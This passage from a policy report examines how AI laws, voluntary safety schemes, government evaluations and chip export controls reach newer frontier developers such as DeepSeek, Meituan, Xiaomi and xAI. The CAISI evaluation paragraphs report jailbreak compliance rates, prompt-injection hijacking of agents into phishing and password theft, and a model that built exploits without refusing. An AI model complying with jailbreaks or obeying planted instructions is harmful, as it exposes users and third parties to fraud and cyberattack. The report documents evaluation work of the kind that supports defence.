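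DeepSeek is a closer case. SB 53 counts companies under common control as affiliates, and Liang appears to control both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, which managed about $15 billion in 2021. If High-Flyer charged clients 1% of assets and 20% of gains, which are common rates for such funds but not its published terms, the 1% fee would bring in $150 million a year. To reach the $500 million threshold, the fund would need gains of $1.75 billion, a return of about 12%. Whether DeepSeek counts as a large developer could therefore depend on the fund's returns the year before, even if its AI work stayed the same.

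An outside investor becomes an affiliate only if the investment brings control. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek would therefore not add Tencent's revenue to DeepSeek's as long as Liang keeps control. xAI passed the test more easily because Musk also controlled X and SpaceX before the companies merged.

The revenue test has so far made no difference to newcomers from other industries, because a developer has to cross the compute threshold first. Meituan, Nvidia and Amazon have ample revenue, but none is known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

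### Outside the threshold or outside the jurisdiction

A law can fail to cover a newcomer because the company's model is too small or because the law does not apply where the company operates. DeepSeek's V3 is an example of the first. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even from a third country, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). DeepSeek's location in China therefore did not exempt it from the fuller duties, but V3's training compute was too low to trigger the Act's presumption that they applied.

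Aramco's Metabrain passed the EU threshold if its announced size is right, but EU law may not cover it because Aramco built it for its own staff and has not offered it to European customers. A Chinese company could train an even larger model, above 10²⁶ FLOP, solely for use in China. Neither the EU nor the American states would then have a clear right to be told about it.

As written, the American state laws apply broadly. New York's covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. California's has no express territorial limit, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A $1 million penalty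 would still be hard to collect from a company in Beijing with no American assets. Chinese newcomers do have to follow China's own rules for public AI services, which have no compute threshold.

Whether a law covers state institutes and volunteer groups depends on how it defines a developer. New York's law defines a "person" as a nongovernmental organisation or individual, including any "group of persons acting in concert". The definition seems to include a volunteer collective such as EleutherAI but not a government research centre such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The law also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so the institute would be covered there if it put a large enough model on the market.

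### Proposed alternatives

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is becoming a poor trigger for regulation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Reasoning models also do better with more computing time per answer, which training compute doesn't include.

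Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is hard to define. A regulator has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, to repeat work after a crash, or to run a failed experiment. If a model keeps learning after release, all its everyday use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have an incentive to choose whichever way of counting kept them below the threshold.

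They suggest regulating developers instead, such as any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They also consider mixed triggers, such as covering all the risky activities of any company that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a narrower test for federal law in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The law would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The two thresholds are currently close, because 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million on H100s running at 40% of peak performance and priced at $2 an hour each. If computing became half as expensive, a company could cross the compute threshold for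 about $70 million and stay outside the rules unless other training runs brought its spending for the year to $100 million. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

A law could also use a moving threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest training run known at the time. Or it could use a capability test, which would cover models that perform nearly as well as the leading ones. In the last column of this table, the limit is six months behind the leaders, a figure chosen only for comparison.

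| Model | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | One-tenth of the largest known run | Less than six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Unclear | No | Yes | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probably not | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Grok 3 | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pangu Ultra | Unclear | No | No | Yes, by Huawei's own tests |
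| LongCat-Flash | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4 | Unclear | No | No | No, by CAISI's estimate |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes, if Nvidia spends its budget evenly | No | No | No |
| MAI-Base-2 | Almost certainly | No | Borderline | Unclear |

The spending test would cover some newcomers that the compute thresholds miss. Nvidia plans to spend several times the limit on open-weight models. Xiaomi, which budgets about $2.8 billion a year for AI, would qualify if at least about a third of that went to general-purpose research. Meituan had invested only about $1.4 billion in AI in total by October 2025, so it may have stayed below the limit every year.

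The spending test would have worked badly for DeepSeek in early 2025, when it mattered most. Some outside estimates of the company's total hardware costs at that time were above $1 billion and others were below, and those costs had built up over several years. DeepSeek is private and can hide its spending more easily than a listed company such as Meituan, so a regulator would have needed access to its accounts. Its recent funding makes it much more likely to meet the test now.

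The moving threshold also gives odd results. In September 2023 GPT-4 was the largest known run, so the threshold, one-tenth of that, was 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which Falcon-180B exceeded. In January 2025, if Llama 3.1 405B was the largest, the threshold was 3.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is slightly above that, and the figure for V3 is slightly below. A month later Grok 3 would have raised the threshold to 3.5 × 10²⁵, far above both DeepSeek models. A developer's status could change without it doing anything, and it can have trouble complying with a rule that depends on its rivals' secret training runs.

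Only the capability test clearly covers R1. But it cannot cover Metabrain, which has no public scores, and its result can depend on who does the testing. DeepSeek and CAISI, for example, gave different estimates of V4's lag.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper objection to triggers based on dangerous capabilities is that companies have a reason not to look for such a capability if finding it brings them under regulation. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. The objection is weaker for newcomers that release open weights, because officials can look for the capability themselves.

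### Whether a narrow scope makes sense

Legislators kept the laws narrow partly to spare small companies. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature says it wants to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This is a good reason to exempt a university project or a volunteer collective, which could spend a large part of its budget on compliance, but a weak reason to exempt Meituan or Nvidia, which have large legal staffs. A law could protect small developers with a revenue or spending test and still use a lower compute threshold for large companies.

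Regulators' limited time is a stronger reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that governments have few people who understand advanced AI and should concentrate them on the companies where unfamiliar risks are most likely to appear. They expect that to mean five to ten firms in the United States. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would give officials hundreds of models to examine. But lowering the states' threshold to the EU's 10²⁵ would add far fewer, since the known models above that level come from about 14 developers. A regulator could check on that many developers without scrutinizing them all equally.

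The largest developers also tend to reach new capabilities first. Officials who study those companies closely can learn what to test for before cheaper models catch up. The six largest known training runs of 2025 all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which supports this approach. ARI limits its proposal to a handful of well-resourced developers for the same reason, and it considers the most serious risks to be concentrated among them.

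However, a warning about a capability is useful only if someone can act on it. When a newcomer releases an open-weight model six or eight months after the leaders, the danger may already be known, but nobody can recall the copies, and an incumbent's safeguards do not protect against a model that lacks them. Whether a narrow law is enough therefore depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being the first to have a capability, regulating the leaders covers most of it. If it comes from passing a fixed level, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, every later model that passes that level matters, and there will be more of these models as costs fall.

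Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities could spread this way and that regulating the largest developers would then not be enough. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own and would also be needed for defence. If only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier were building the dangerous systems, a separate set of rules could cover them. If there were too many for that, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that restricting who may possess powerful models would work without close international cooperation. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

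They are less convincing when they predict that the companies at the frontier will change much more slowly than the models, so that a trigger based on companies would need fewer updates. That is true of the biggest spenders, but a company that probably spent less than their proposed limit briefly came within three months of the leaders with R1, and Xiaomi went from a 7-billion-parameter model to one of the world's ten highest-ranked in under a year. A spending test might have covered Xiaomi, but only if officials had thought to ask the phone maker for its AI budget.

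Companies might also try to avoid a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier, but this argument is weaker for newcomers that nobody is watching yet.

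Compute thresholds still have one practical advantage over capability tests, which is that a developer can tell before training whether it will cross one. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to favour definitions that let developers know this in advance, are simple to apply and can be checked by outsiders. It also requires the department to keep the definitions focused on developers at the frontier. These aims conflict in a case like DeepSeek's, where the compute was easy to calculate but was a poor guide to how good the model would be. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

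## What overseers did when newcomers appeared

Officials acted against DeepSeek well before any AI law applied to it. On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it kept the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

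The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek than it had against ChatGPT, which had taken it four months. Data protection law covers any company that handles Europeans' personal data, whatever its models cost to train. But the order applied only to DeepSeek's own service, and anyone in Italy could still download R1 and run it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal, and Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. None of these authorities asked whether R1 could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.

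### How long each newcomer waited

This table covers the period from each newcomer's first competitive model, or the best candidate for it, to early December 2026. It leaves out China's rules, which work differently.

| Newcomer and model | First known inquiry or official accusation about its AI | First known government test |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon-180B (September 2023) | None after 39 months | None |
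| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | 8 days after (Italy) | 8 months after (US) |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) | 19 months after (US) | 10 months after (US, censorship only) |
| xAI, Grok 3 (February 2025) | 6 months before (Ireland) | None |
| Meituan, LongCat-Flash (September 2025) | None after 15 months | None |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro (March 2026) | None after 8 months | None |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | None after 6 months | None |

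xAI attracted attention early because of X. Ireland's data protection regulator went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. Alibaba's first test was incidental, since CAISI included one of its Qwen models only for comparison when it measured censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

"None" means that no published test or inquiry is known, though officials also test models privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), mentions internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 but does not name the models. NIST's list of news from CAISI has no entry for Meituan or Xiaomi, but it also omits the Kimi K2 Thinking test, so it is not a complete record.

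### What the American tests measured

CAISI has become much faster since its first test of DeepSeek.

| Model | Release | Results published | Days between | Subjects reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Ability, censorship, adoption |
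| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 7 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Ability, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Cyber ability, safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | Cyber ability |

The evaluation of R1 took so long partly because the mandate for it came late. CAISI took its present form in June 2025, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. It published its DeepSeek results ten weeks later.

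In that first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as the American models to be hijacked, that is, to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

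Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind", but the size of the gap depended on the skill tested. CAISI later listed scores for the same models. On a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0 and GPT-5 scored 89.8. On CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, V3.1 scored 36.7 and GPT-5 scored 65.6.

In 2025, CAISI found that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's V3.1 for 35% less on average. Its later evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 found that model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The V4 evaluation gave no results for hijacking or jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the worst problems from 2025.

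The most thorough published test was CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the AI start-up Z.ai, which CAISI finished in 22 days. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used jailbreaks, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step, without any stated bad intent, it never refused. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards.

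Faster tests cover less. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results before Moonshot was due to release the weights, when such results are most useful. But they could run only some of their tests on the version Moonshot was hosting, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report published on Huxiu. Officials could probably run a few automated tests in that time, but not an assessment like the one of GLM-5.2.

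Other governments have begun to test the same models. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as a closed model released five months earlier. V4 did worse than a model seven months older on a simulated attack on a company network, but each attempt cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

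UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4 because each was possibly the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means the institute may never test a newcomer's model that ranks third or fourth among open models.

### Who joined the voluntary schemes

Voluntary schemes could in principle include newcomers that laws miss. The next table covers four incumbents (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) and 13 newcomers. Seven are based outside China: Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Aramco, the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI. The six in China are DeepSeek, Ubiquant, Huawei, Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi.

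| Scheme or practice | Incumbents (of 4) | Newcomers outside China (of 7) | Newcomers in China (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US government testing agreements, August 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 0 | 0 | At least 3 |
| EU code of practice, first signatories, August 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Published safety framework by the end of 2025 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

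Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024, and four more joined later. Only four of the 20 were incumbents. The others included Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and Nvidia, so the organisers clearly looked beyond the famous laboratories.

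They also looked beyond Western companies. Three Chinese start-ups, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, signed, but none of the six Chinese newcomers did. DeepSeek was still little known abroad. But in December 2024, a month before it released R1, it joined Alibaba, Huawei and others in signing safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. The 17 signatories promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be open about their safety practices.

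The EU code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are the four newcomers with published safety frameworks. The Technology Innovation Institute signed in Seoul, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not include it in its December 2025 list of 12 companies with such frameworks.

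A risk evaluation of an actual model is better evidence of what a developer does than a framework, which states what the developer intends to do. At least three of the 13 newcomers have published such an evaluation, but the best-known ones came late. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report on it six weeks later. Amazon took about two months to publish its evaluation of Nova Premier, and DeepSeek took eight months to publish detailed safety tests of R1.

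Incumbents have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety results about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. But unlike most newcomers, both companies had regularly published such reports.

Z.ai's record shows that a developer's practice can improve. It published no safety results with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, although it had signed the Seoul commitments. But in August it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment still came too late to influence the release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,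 date the assessment to 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out.

### China's filing rules

China's regulators probably knew about Chinese newcomers before other countries' regulators did. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The process is the same whatever the company's industry or the model's size. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. Xiaomi's early language model did so in May 2024, 22 months before MiMo-V2-Pro.

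Under the official guidance for these assessments, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them. 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

These tests deal mainly with banned political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, and a model that is very good at writing exploits could easily pass them. The rules also exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so Meituan may not have needed to file anything when it anonymously released LongCat-2.0 on OpenRouter, an American service. China's system makes it hard for a consumer company to launch a chatbot unnoticed, but it gives officials little information about the risks that most concern the British and American institutes.

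### Controlling chips instead of models

The United States has also tried to control newcomers through their hardware. Its October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once, one on calculation and one on the speed of links to other chips:

operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number ≥ 4,800, and link speed ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, and the chip's links run at 600 gigabytes per second, which put it just over the rules' threshold. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 and could keep them under the rules.

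Nvidia's H800 scores almost 16,000 on the first limit, more than three times the threshold, but it was legal to sell because Nvidia had slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second, below the second limit. DeepSeek used it to train V3. In October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out, the US government dropped the link test and restricted the H800. The controls made DeepSeek's work harder but did not stop it from training a model close to the frontier.

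Meituan went further and trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Huawei chips. This makes the controls less effective at limiting who can build a large model, but the cluster was less powerful than the number of chips suggests. Huawei's Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's theoretical peak performance, and the newer 910C has about four-fifths. Depending on which chips Meituan used, its cluster was equivalent to between 16,000 and 40,000 H100s. xAI had installed 100,000 H100s two years earlier.

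The controls therefore still limited how much computing power Chinese newcomers could get, and they probably raised its cost. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and running experiments or training models. Controls aimed at individual companies also have limits. Z.ai had been on the US government's list of restricted buyers for 17 months when it released GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model of the time.

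Chip controls are also a poor way to find out what a developer is doing, because officials learn nothing about a buyer's models by refusing a sale. They can learn more from sales they approve. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, the Emirati company that worked with MBZUAI on K2 Think, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. The reporting requirements gave American officials a continuing source of information about a foreign newcomer's partner, which they do not have for Meituan.

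### June 2026 and the distillation advisory

In June 2026 OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as Conner reported in *Lawfare*. Within days Meituan published the weights of LongCat-2.0 for anyone to download. No government is known to have asked Meituan to wait or to have tested the model before its release.

The contrast is striking, but the two cases are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 was probably the more capable model, so officials had better reason to worry about it. They also had more influence over OpenAI, an American company that had been working with government testers since 2024. Still, LongCat-2.0 had been available under another name for two months through an American company, where officials could have tested it like any other customer.

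American officials have since put pressure on Chinese developers in other ways. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation from American models, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash two days later. China's commerce ministry had already rejected a similar accusation against Moonshot in July, and Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that month.

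Congress instead investigated American companies that used Chinese models. From April to November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track because a company can adapt and rename a model before building it into a product.

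The committees, which were arguing for tougher policies, also described attacks on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cited, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The incident does not show that the attacker needed DeepSeek's model in particular, but it suggests that a newcomer's model can be useful to criminals even when it is months behind the frontier.

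### New, foreign, open-weight or small

Being new does not explain the gaps very well. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia joined voluntary schemes before they had models near the frontier, while Z.ai, which had been releasing language models since March 2021, was not included in a published American test until July 2026. Company size does not explain them very well either, since Meituan and Xiaomi are among China's largest consumer companies. They are small only in training compute, which matters for the laws but has not determined which models officials test.

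Location explains more, because it affects what officials can ask for. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's page under its new name, lists the centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with private developers and assessing "adversary" systems. American companies can therefore agree to tests before release, while Chinese developers can usually expect them afterwards. A state institute in Abu Dhabi fits neither group well, which may be why there is no known government test of Falcon or K2 Horizon.

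Open weights make a developer's models easier to test, but the developer becomes harder to restrain because a bad result can't delay a release that has already happened. This applies to incumbents as well as newcomers. Meta's Llama models had the same drawback for years.

The clearest difference in how officials treated Chinese open-weight models was between those they thought might be the best and the rest. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, roughly equals GLM-5.3 in general ability, by Xiaomi's own figures. American and Japanese institutes published tests of GLM-5.3, whose maker had announced that it was unusually good at hacking, but no government is known to have published a test of MiMo. Officials may have had good reason to prioritize GLM-5.3, but they would still need at least a quick test of MiMo to know whether it has similar skills that Xiaomi did not advertise.
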